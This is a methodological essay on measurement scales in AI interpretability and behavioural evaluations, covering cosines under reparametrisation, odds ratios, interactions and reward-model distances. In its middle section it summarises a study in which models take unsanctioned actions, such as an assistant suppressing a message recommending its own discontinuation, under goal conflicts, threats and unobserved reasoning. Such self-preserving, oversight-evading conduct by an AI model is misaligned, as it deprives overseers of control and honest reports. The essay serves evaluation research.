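We can also repair cosines by changing the inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be perpendicular. Under further assumptions, this leads them to

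⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y,

where x and y are differences between unembedding vectors and C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. They call this a causal inner product.

A change of coordinates alters C in a way that cancels its effect on x and y. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Dividing the first entry of every unembedding vector by 10 turns C into diag(0.01, 1) and its inverse into diag(100, 1). The two vectors become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their inner product is 100 × 0.01 − 1 = 0, as before. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector has no effect either, because it leaves the covariance unchanged.

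However, requiring concepts to be independent leaves d free parameters. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing the values. The covariance also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, as centring does.

A later test suggests that perpendicularity under this inner product shows little about a model. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* examines follow-up work that used the same approach to study hierarchies such as "mammal" within "animal" in Gemma-2B. The critics repeated the analysis with emotions and with categories of random, unrelated objects. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although the critics had expected them to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories showed the same geometry as the real ones, and so did an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

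Multiplying by C⁻¹ amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors, which spreads them out as evenly as possible. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also almost perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, their cosines are typically about 0.02 in magnitude. We should therefore expect cosines near zero by default, even for concepts that the model doesn't use.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to a model's representations of different languages, and treats values near zero as a sign that two languages are separable. Values far from zero are more informative, because random directions would rarely produce them.

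### Must an explanation survive every permitted change?

Yao and colleagues argue that a metric meant to describe a model's function must stay the same whenever the function does. They hold that a number which changes while the function stays the same is a property of the particular weights. Anyone who generalises from such a number should show that it is stable across training runs. Lee and Kondor add that studying a single fixed model doesn't solve the problem, because a restricted probe may find a property in one set of coordinates and miss it in another. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call more broadly for researchers to say which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart and to limit their claims accordingly.

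The opposing view starts from the fact that a trained network has one actual set of weights. "Adding this vector of length 5 at layer 12 raises the refusal rate from 10% to 90%" is a precise, testable claim about a specific model, and engineers who want to control that model need nothing more. Joshi and colleagues describe a related movement, pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable success rather than by whether they explain the model.

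Training can also favour some coordinates. Weight decay, for example, favours balanced query and key matrices, because these have the smallest total squared length for a given set of attention scores. In a model without rotary embeddings, exact balance would leave only rotations free, so the cosines between keys would be well defined. Kim's factors are close to 1, which suggests that real models are fairly close to balanced in overall scale. But the coordinates that training favours are not necessarily the best for a given purpose, since pruning the ELECTRA model in its original weights gave far worse results.

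Requiring more invariance can make a measure useless. Yao and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues' result that, when activation vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs, a similarity measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between any two full-rank sets of activations. With 4,096 entries and 1,000 texts, for example, it would rate all such pairs of models as equally similar. Researchers therefore often use measures that are unchanged only by rotations and a common rescaling.

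Removing redundancy can also make individual parameters harder to interpret. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (2025) studies models that predict biological function from genetic sequence. In many of these models, researchers can read single parameters as the effects of single variants only if the model has redundant parameters.

The neuroscience paper *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) models four neurons that encode an angle. Rotating all their preferred angles by the same amount preserves the information they carry, but changes the similarity between their responses to two perpendicular directions from 0 to as much as 0.5. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say this sensitivity to rotation can be "either a bug or a feature", depending on the scientific goal.

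Requiring an explanation to survive every change that preserves the output is too strict for interpretability. Two programs could return identical sums, one by running an addition algorithm and the other by looking up the answer in a table, and a claim about which method a network uses should not survive swapping one for the other. The requirement is more reasonable for changes that only rewrite the same computation in new coordinates, such as the paired changes to queries and keys. These can change the cosine between two keys without changing the attention scores, so the cosine can't by itself show that a head treats two tokens alike.

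We also can't tell from symmetry alone which published results are wrong. Symmetry means that a reported number could have been different, but trained models may not differ enough to change the conclusion. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis on models trained from different random starting values, or by applying changes that the symmetry allows and that are as large as the imbalances in real models.

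## Percentage points, odds and interactions in behavioural evaluations

Behavioural evaluations avoid the problem of coordinates because they record only what a model does. A researcher runs the model many times and counts how often it lies to a user, for example. The result is a proportion, which is on an absolute scale, so neither "the model lied in 10% of runs" nor "the new model lies 9 percentage points less often" needs rescaling. But if someone treats a change in the rate as a change in an underlying propensity to lie, their conclusion depends on how the propensity is related to the rate.

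### Three ways to compare two rates

Suppose a safety instruction lowers the misbehaviour rate from 10% to 1% in one model and from 60% to 51% in another. Both rates fall by 9 percentage points. The risk ratio is the new rate divided by the old rate. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds, where the odds for a rate p are p/(1 − p).

| Measure | 10% → 1% | 60% → 51% |
|---|---|---|
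| Percentage points | −9 | −9 |
| Risk ratio of misbehaving | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Risk ratio of behaving | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Odds ratio of misbehaving | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Odds ratio of behaving | 11 | 1.44 |

If we count good behaviour instead of bad, the first model goes from 90% to 99% and the second from 40% to 49%. The risk ratio of misbehaving shows a much larger effect on the first model, but the risk ratio of behaving shows a larger effect on the second. So comparing risk ratios is meaningful only if we say which outcome we counted. The odds ratio inverts, from 1/11 to 11 for the first model, so it ranks the two effects the same way whichever outcome we count. The difference in percentage points only changes sign.

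### Why *Propensity Inference* uses odds ratios

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what makes language models take unsanctioned actions, meaning actions that violate norms or people's intentions. At the UK AI Security Institute, they built 11 test environments from six scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In others, the model filters spam, reviews security alerts or drafts emails. A language model judged whether each run contained the unsanctioned action.

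They varied 12 factors independently of one another:

- The six strategic factors should matter to a system that plans towards goals. They are whether the prompt states a goal, whether people's goals conflict with it, whether the model is under threat, whether people will review its actions, whether the unsanctioned action would work, and whether its reasoning is private.
- The six non-strategic factors are instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, to act independently or to reason in a certain way, the amount of irrelevant content, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

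They then fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the factors add up in log odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12)

Here p is the rate of unsanctioned action, b is a baseline for each pair of model and environment, and c_k(F_k) is what the current value of factor k adds. Exponentiating the difference between two values of c_k gives an odds ratio.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% seems much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 percentage points. Rises from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% each roughly double the odds, so they count as about equal on this scale. Preferring odds ratios is a judgement about which changes should count as equal, and the test for meaningfulness does not settle it because percentage points pass that test too.

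Of 628,653 runs from 23 models, 21% contained an unsanctioned action. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. When stated goals or goal conflicts had a significant effect, they made unsanctioned actions more likely in 92% of cases. Whether the action would work made little difference. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regressions explained, and for 30% to 70% in most models.

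More capable models also seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this apparent sensitivity came from one environment, in which a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned but may have been harmless. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

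If a model in the same environment misbehaves in 0 of 500 runs without a conflict and in 250 of 500 with one, the rate rises by 50 percentage points but the observed odds ratio is infinite. A Bayesian regression keeps the estimate finite by starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible values. The prior in *Propensity Inference* gives a 95% chance that the odds ratio of a two-valued factor lies between about 1/16 and 16. When a behaviour almost never occurs in one condition, the reported odds ratio therefore depends partly on the prior.

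The paper loosely describes a 2:1 odds ratio as a doubling of the rate, which is roughly right for rare behaviours but can mislead for common ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89% of runs in one email environment, and doubling those odds would raise the rate only to 94%.

### The case for percentage points

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model usually cares about expected harm, which is the number of opportunities to misbehave times the rate of misbehaviour times the harm per incident, and so is linear in the rate. If each of the two models in the first table has a million opportunities, the safety instruction prevents 90,000 incidents in both. If the incidents are equally harmful, the instruction is equally valuable in both models, even though the odds ratios are 1/11 and 0.69. With the same number of opportunities, a rise from 1% to 2% adds 10,000 incidents and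 a rise from 33% to 50% adds 170,000, although the odds ratios are about the same.

Percentage points are harder to carry over from a test to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned actions in the first versions of their environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. The rates in such tests are a poor guide to the rates in ordinary use. If the real rate is 0.1%, an instruction can't lower it by 9 points. An odds ratio of 1/11 would lower it to 0.009%, which is possible, though we would need evidence that the odds ratio is the same in both settings. A researcher could therefore estimate the odds ratio in a test, apply it to the rate in real use, and base the decision on the resulting difference in percentage points.

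### When two causes combine

Two causes interact if together they do more or less than their separate effects combined. Whether they do can depend on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs. Adding a stated goal to the prompt raises this to 5%, as does adding a threat instead, and adding both raises it to 15%.

| How separate effects combine | Expected rate with both | The observed 15% is |
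|---|---|---|
| Add percentage points | 9% | higher |
| Multiply risk ratios of misbehaving | 25% | lower |
| Multiply risk ratios of behaving | 8.8% | higher |
| Multiply odds ratios | 21.5% | lower |

Each factor alone raises the rate from 1% to 5%. In percentage points, each adds 4, so we expect 1 + 4 + 4 = 9% with both. The observed rate is higher, so the factors seem to reinforce each other. In odds, each factor multiplies the baseline of 1/99 by 99/19, or about 5.2. Applying both factors, which is the same as adding their effects in log odds, gives odds of 0.27 and a rate of 21.5%. The observed rate is lower than this, so the factors seem to weaken each other.

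The third row gives the expected rate if the goal and the threat each have their own independent chance of triggering misbehaviour. A researcher who believes in such triggers has a reason to use this row, and one who believes that prompts raise or lower a hidden propensity may have a reason to use log odds. Without a belief of this kind, "the goal and the threat reinforce each other" is not a meaningful claim about the model's propensity, though "the rate with both is 6 points higher than the sum predicts" is still a meaningful claim about rates.

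### Removable interactions

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) explains it with a drive of 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The time saved by the same 10 km/h increase depends on the starting speed, so two causes whose effects add on one scale interact on the other.

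Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, applied the point to memory experiments. He imagined people trying to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. If the share of correct answers falls further in one condition, a psychologist may conclude that people forget faster there. This conclusion is about the quality of the stored information, which the experiment doesn't measure directly. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could relate quality to the share of correct answers. On two of them, quality also falls faster in that condition. On the third it falls equally fast in both, and on the fourth more slowly.

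An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the scale makes it disappear. The interaction in the table is removable because the combined rate (15%) is higher than the rate for each factor alone (5%), which is higher than the baseline (1%). An increasing transformation can therefore make the gap between 5% and 15% equal to the gap between 1% and 5%.

No increasing transformation of the rates can remove a crossover interaction. Suppose an urgent tone raises the misbehaviour rate from 5% to 10% when the prompt states no goal, but lowers it from 20% to 12% when the prompt states one. Any such transformation preserves the order of the rates, so the effect of urgency has opposite signs on every scale it produces.

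A finding of no interaction can also depend on the scale. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time with neither factor present, 5% with either one alone and 9% with both, the effects add up in percentage points but not in log odds. *Propensity Inference* briefly checks for interactions in log odds between whether an action would work and three other factors, and finds none that are significant. This does not show that the same factors add up in percentage points. Collecting more data doesn't remove the dependence on scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, shows that if two causes add up on one scale, a large enough sample will reveal an interaction on any nonlinear rescaling of it.

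Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extended Loftus's argument from interactions to the average effects of each factor. An experiment with two factors at two levels each has three effects: the average effect of each factor and their interaction. They argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the crossover example, the smallest is the average effect of urgency. Urgency adds 5 points in one case and subtracts 8 in the other, so on average it lowers the rate by 1.5 points. In log odds it adds 0.75 and subtracts 0.61, so on average it raises them. We can therefore say that the effect of urgency depends on the goal, but not whether urgency generally makes the model behave better or worse.

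Knowing the shape of the curve between propensity and rate allows more conclusions. Loftus shows that an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic one, supports no more conclusions than an arbitrary increasing curve, because it bends upwards in one part and downwards in another. But if all four rates lie in the lower half of a logistic curve, the curve bends only upwards over that range. Rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 9% then imply that the two factors weaken each other's effect on the propensity, whatever the exact shape of the bend.

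Experiments with three levels of each factor offer another test, called double cancellation. Call the levels of one factor p, q and r, and those of the other a, b and c. Suppose some increasing scale makes all their effects add up. If the rate for r with b exceeds the rate for q with c, and the rate for q with a exceeds the rate for p with b, then on that scale

r + b > q + c and q + a > p + b.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q leaves r + a > p + c, so the rate for r with a must exceed the rate for p with c. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two comparisons hold (70% > 65% and 45% > 35%), but the third fails (50% < 55%). No rescaling can remove this interaction, even though neither factor reverses the order of the other's levels.

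### Which inferences remain valid

In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) uses Loftus's argument to distinguish statistical hypotheses from research hypotheses. A statistical hypothesis is about the data from a particular experiment, such as the rates at which people recall letters. A research hypothesis is broader, and is often about an attribute that nobody measured, such as the strength of a memory. In one of his examples, recall falls more in group A (about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 in group B), but memory strength falls more in group B (0.3, compared with 0.2 in group A).

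According to Mayo-Wilson, we can validly infer a claim about an attribute from the same claim about its measurements if the claim about the attribute is meaningful and the measurements are a permissible scale for that attribute. For the claim "the propensity fell more in model A than in model B", these conditions require the propensity to be on an interval scale and the rate to be a linear function of it. If the log odds are linear in the propensity instead, we can make the inference from the log odds. *Discourse on measurement* notes that scientists often accept an interval scale for memory strength, but that assuming more than an increasing relation between memory strength and recall would be contentious. The same seems true of a model's propensity to deceive.

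These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A comparison of averages can hold on every increasing scale, as with the hardness of minerals. This happens, for example, when every prompt in one set produces a higher rate than every prompt in another. Mayo-Wilson also points out that many strong arguments are not mathematically valid, so a conclusion that fails the conditions may still be reasonable.

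Loftus accepted the operationalist reply, that recall rates define memory, if the rates matter in themselves, for example because they predict performance on other tasks. But he thought response probabilities were interesting only for what they reflect about a theory. That view is too strict for AI evaluations, since a company that deploys a model has good reason to care how often the model leaks confidential files, whatever its underlying propensity.

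### Claims that prompt features combine

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 conditions, which combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. They added up the separate effects of these constraints in percentage points. In the GPT-4o family, combined constraints lowered the pass rate by 3 to 12 points more than this sum, a pattern they call super-additive. The largest excess was 12.2 points, or 20 problems, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency.

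Constraints can lower a pass rate by more percentage points together than the sum of their separate drops, even with no interaction in log odds. Suppose the pass rate is 90% and each of three constraints halves the odds of passing. Each constraint alone lowers the rate to 81.8%, so subtracting all three drops from 90% gives 65.5%. Halving the odds three times gives 52.9%, which is 12.5 points lower.

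But Jadhav and colleagues also report that constraints that are neutral or even helpful alone can cause large losses together, and this claim holds under any increasing rescaling of the pass rate. If no constraint lowers the pass rate by itself, adding their effects on any such scale gives a predicted rate at or above the baseline. A combined rate below the baseline is therefore an interaction on all of these scales. Since each factor has three levels, double cancellation could also be used to look for other interactions that no rescaling removes.

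Some researchers look for interactions in log odds instead, as *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) does for manipulative prompts. Some evidence suggests that this is a natural scale for prompts. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) measured how small, irrelevant details of a prompt shift a model's choice between two answers. The sum of the details' separate effects in log odds typically explained about three quarters of the variation among new prompts. If effects usually add up in log odds, a departure from the sum is more informative on that scale.

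A more basic mistake is to infer an interaction whenever a combination has a larger effect than each part alone. In the example with a baseline of 1%, a combined rate of 9% would exceed the 5% for each factor, even though the effects just add up in percentage points. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake is common in audits of intersectional bias, where a model treats people with several marginalised identities differently from what one would expect from each identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference in a plot of the two ratings, because 3² + 4² = 5². Many audits would flag Muslim women because 5 is larger than 3 or 4.

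Rahul and colleagues instead predict each group's ratings by adding up the separate effects of its members' identities, then measure how far the actual ratings are from this prediction. To see how large a distance chance could produce, they keep the predictions, randomly flip the signs of the individual deviations, and repeat the analysis 2,000 times. They tested both approaches on 150 artificial datasets of 738 groups each, with no interactions. The usual criterion, with the usual significance test, flagged 66.1 groups per dataset, and theirs flagged 0.09. When they planted interactions, their method found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32%, even with the improved significance test.

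They then had 13 open models rate 10,000 fictional Indian people on 82 questionnaire items. On average per model, their method flagged 22 of the 738 groups and the usual criterion flagged 52, but only about 9 were flagged by both. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation, although their direction depended on the wording of the prompt.

This method separates interactions from additive effects on a given scale, but it doesn't show whether an interaction would disappear on another scale. Rounding, for example, is a nonlinear change of scale that can create interactions. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial ratings, which contained no interactions, to the four or five options of a questionnaire, about three groups per dataset departed noticeably from the additive prediction. Real questionnaire answers are always rounded in this way.

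### Claims that model components combine

Researchers make similar claims about parts of a model when they compare the effect of ablating several components at once to the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference of 2 in favour of the right one consists of equal contributions of 1 from two attention heads. Removing either head lowers the probability of the right answer from 88% to 73%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. The joint loss of 38 percentage points exceeds the sum of the separate losses, which is 30, so the heads seem to cooperate even though their contributions to the logit difference are additive.

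KL divergence is even more misleading here because, for small changes in the logits, it grows with the square of the change. Two heads that change the logits in exactly the same way have a joint KL about four times that of each head, or twice the sum of their separate KLs. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For two types of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together produced a KL 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum of their separate KLs. The paper interprets this as dependence between the heads. But ten heads that don't influence one another would give the same ratios if their effects were small and equal in size and their changes to the logits had an average correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05.

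The logit difference is a better scale for such claims because the components' direct contributions to it add up, apart from the final normalisation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in the IOI task, along with backup heads that take over when these are missing. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum. This is good evidence that the effect of some heads depends on whether others are present, because a change of scale alone would probably have affected the random set too if its total effect was similar.

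Dividing the interaction by the expected effect brings back the problem of small denominators. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, the largest ratio was 0.678, from an interaction of only 0.122 and an expected effect of 0.180. The clearest interaction, −1.806 in AlphaMed-8B, had a ratio of −0.237. The paper therefore bases its conclusion on the interaction itself.

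### Temperature and pooling

The sampling temperature also changes behaviour rates. If a model decides between two actions with a single token, dividing the logits by T divides the log odds by T. Rates of 10% and 1% at T = 1 become 25% and 9.1% at T = 2, and 1.2% and 0.01% at T = 0.5. The difference between them is 9 points at T = 1, 16 at T = 2 and 1.2 at T = 0.5, and the odds ratios are 11, 3.3 and 121. Under greedy decoding, both rates are zero. Actions that take many tokens have no such simple formula, so a researcher has to measure the rate at the temperature users will use. Järviniemi and colleagues sampled at T = 1. Jadhav and colleagues used greedy decoding for all models except o3-mini, so most of their pass rates are shares of problems solved and don't show how reliably a model would solve any one problem when sampled.

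Odds ratios have a further peculiarity when researchers pool prompts with different baselines. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 9 on two prompts, and the researcher runs each prompt equally often with and without it:

| | Without instruction | With instruction | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| Prompt 2 | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
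| Pooled | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The pooled odds ratio is 5.4, although it is 9 on each prompt. Confounding does not explain the gap, because both conditions contain the same mix of prompts. Pooling does not affect the difference in percentage points, because the pooled difference is the average of the differences on each prompt. The odds ratio of 9 describes the effect on a given prompt, and 5.4 describes the effect on the overall rate. Both are correct, but a study that pools more varied prompts will tend to report an odds ratio closer to 1, even if the instruction works equally well.

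*Propensity Inference* partly avoids this by giving each model-environment pair its own baseline. But the environments also vary in details that the main regression leaves out, and some of these, such as how theatrical a security alert sounds, had large effects. The reported odds ratios are therefore probably somewhat closer to 1 than they would be with these details held fixed.

In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) describe the same problem in statistical models of friendship networks. The coefficients, which work like log odds ratios, depend on how much variation the model leaves unexplained, so they usually can't be compared between datasets. They cite work showing that this happens even if the omitted causes are unrelated to the ones under study, and that pooling several networks can give a coefficient the wrong sign. They propose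 also reporting changes in probability, which are more stable when researchers add variables to a model of the same data.

Pooling results across models can also hide effects that differ in direction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) estimates how the language of a prompt affects models' responses to harmful and benign requests. Language has opposite effects in different models, and the pooled odds ratios average these together, so the paper also reports the effects for each model separately.

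## Reward scores, utilities, Elo ratings and capability indices

Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves, but they have to infer how good an answer is or how capable a model is. They usually do this from many comparisons, such as which of two answers people preferred or which of two players won. The method assumes that every item has a hidden score s and that

P(a beats b) = F(s(a) − s(b)),

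where F is an increasing curve called the link function. With the usual choice, the logistic curve F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the difference between two scores is the log odds that a wins. Leads of 0, 1 and 2 then give winning chances of 50%, 73% and 88%.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for logits. The width of F sets the unit, as the temperature does for logits. "A leads B by 2" is therefore meaningful once we fix F. If we don't fix its width, only ratios of differences are meaningful.

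The shape of F matters too. Suppose A wins 10 of every 11 games against B, and B wins 10 of every 11 against C. Any increasing F makes these two rating gaps equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. With a logistic curve, A should then lose 1.0% of games against C, but with a normal curve only 0.4%. Enough games between A and C would show which curve fits better. Chess ratings moved from the normal to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted, as Gregory Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

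### Reward models: a separate zero for every prompt

A reward model is a network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers train it on human comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, then use its scores to train a language model. These comparisons constrain only the differences r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any number f(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss, just as adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

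Suppose policy A (a model that chooses answers) gets rewards of 1 and 3 on two prompts, and policy B gets 2 and 3.5. B's average gain over A is 0.75. If we subtract 4 from all rewards on the first prompt, A gets −3 and 3, and B gets −2 and 3.5. The average gain is still 0.75, but the share of B's answers with a positive reward drops from 100% to 50%.

| Statement | Survives a separate shift for each prompt? |
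|---|---|
| "Answer 1 scores 2 more than answer 2 to the same prompt" | yes |
| "On the same prompts, B averages 0.75 more than A" | yes |
| "B outscores A on 70% of prompts" | yes |
| "B's gain over A is larger on coding prompts than on medical ones" | yes |
| "60% of B's answers score above 0" | no |
| "B scores higher on coding prompts than on medical ones" | no |
| "B's average reward is 20% higher than A's" | no |

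A prompt's average reward may carry information, such as how hard the prompt is, but as with the average logit, encoding that information doesn't lower the loss. Comparing rewards across prompts requires training data that link the prompts, such as ratings on a common scale or direct comparisons between answers to different prompts.

The size of a gain also depends on the annotators. Linacre and Wright (1989), in *The Length of a Logit*, point out that the same two performances are further apart in log odds when the judges are more discriminating. If careful annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 88% of cases and hurried ones in 73%, the gap is about 2 for the careful annotators and about 1 for the hurried ones, although the answers are the same. An average gain of 0.75 under one reward model is therefore not necessarily larger than a gain of 0.5 under another.

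### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They start from the usual aim of raising the reward while staying close to a reference model, with a parameter β that sets how strongly the training penalises distance from it. If π is the policy that does this best, then

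r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Training therefore uses only the first term, known as the implicit reward.

Dropping the last term sets the zero point by convention. Suppose β = 1, the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and their rewards are 5 and 4. The best policy gives them 73% and 27%, so their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The difference is still 1, but the second answer now has a negative score, and it would have the same score if the original rewards had been −95 and −96. A negative implicit reward means only that training made the answer less likely than under the reference model, so the answer may still be good. Likewise, if the implicit reward of the preferred answers falls during training, the model has become less likely to write them, but people may like them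 as much as before.

### Distances between reward functions

You can't measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one, or from another learned one, by subtracting their scores. Two reward functions can give very different scores and still favour the same behaviour.

In games and robotics, there are more such differences than in the training of chatbots. There, an action a in state s leads to a new state s′, and the policy tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if

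R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some function Φ of the state. Adding the Φ terms is called potential shaping. Over a whole episode they cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. When people train a language model on preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the answer doesn't determine the next prompt. With no later state, only −Φ(x) remains, which is the separate shift for each prompt.

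Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores these changes. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over random states S and S′ and random actions A. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

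For a reward model that scores single answers, the first step amounts to subtracting the average score of the answers to each prompt. Suppose one model scores two answers to prompt 1 as 3 and 1, and two answers to prompt 2 as 2 and 0. A second model scores the same answers as 13 and 9, and −6 and −10. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.62. After we subtract each prompt's average, the first model's scores are 1, −1, 1, −1 and the second's are 2, −2, 2, −2, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Both models rank the answers to each prompt in the same order, although the second predicts more lopsided preferences.

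The older way to test a learned reward, training a policy on it and watching the result, can mislead. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The policy still goes to A, so the reward passes the test, and the error appears only when A is out of reach. In their experiments, EPIC gave similar results across a range of transition sets, unlike one baseline, and a low EPIC distance predicted that policies trained on the learned reward would do well.

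They also prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward R_B instead of R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ · EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where K is larger the more poorly the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies visit. The distance itself doesn't depend on shaping, but the length ‖R_A‖₂ does. Shaping R_A can therefore loosen the guarantee without changing the loss it bounds.

EPIC's standard form averages over random transitions, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's distance, DARD, accounts for which transitions the environment allows.

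Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from a theorem that says exactly which changes leave the ranking of all policies the same in a given environment. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected reward. EPIC and DARD don't remove the last of these. A STARC distance applies a standard form c that does, divides by its length, and measures the distance between the results:

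d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))),

where n measures length and m measures distance. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it skips the division. One suitable c is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the expected discounted reward from a state under some fixed policy. For single answers to prompts, this is the reward minus the average reward of that policy's answers to the same prompt.

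Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below for any pair of policies, optimal or not. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, since actions might have no effect. The results are compatible because a STARC distance applies to one known environment, while EPIC needs no knowledge of the environment. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, STARC distances could track worst-case loss much more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

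The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances particularly when a dataset contains true rewards, because computing them does not require training a policy. Nobody has the true reward for preferences over chatbot answers, but Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers can still compare learned rewards with one another and look for clusters. Later work such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses datasets that contain few of the possible transitions.

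### Utilities and exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their link function is the normal curve, and each outcome has a mean and a variance. Adding the same constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The utilities are therefore on an interval scale.

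Suppose the fitted utility of saving n lives is ln n + 2.3 in country X and ln n in country Y. Saving 10 lives in X then has a utility of 4.6, twice the 2.3 of saving one. Adding 5 to every utility changes these to 9.6 and 7.3, so the ratio between them is not meaningful. But saving one life in X has the same utility as saving 10 in Y, and this stays true under any increasing transformation, because equal numbers stay equal. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from such equalities, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others.

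An exchange rate should be stated with the quantities compared, because it can change with them. If the utility of n lives were 0.5 ln n + 1.15 in X and ln n in Y, one life in X would equal 3.2 in Y, but 100 lives in X would equal only 32 in Y. The rate also depends on the fitted curves when the researchers never offered the model a choice near the point of indifference.

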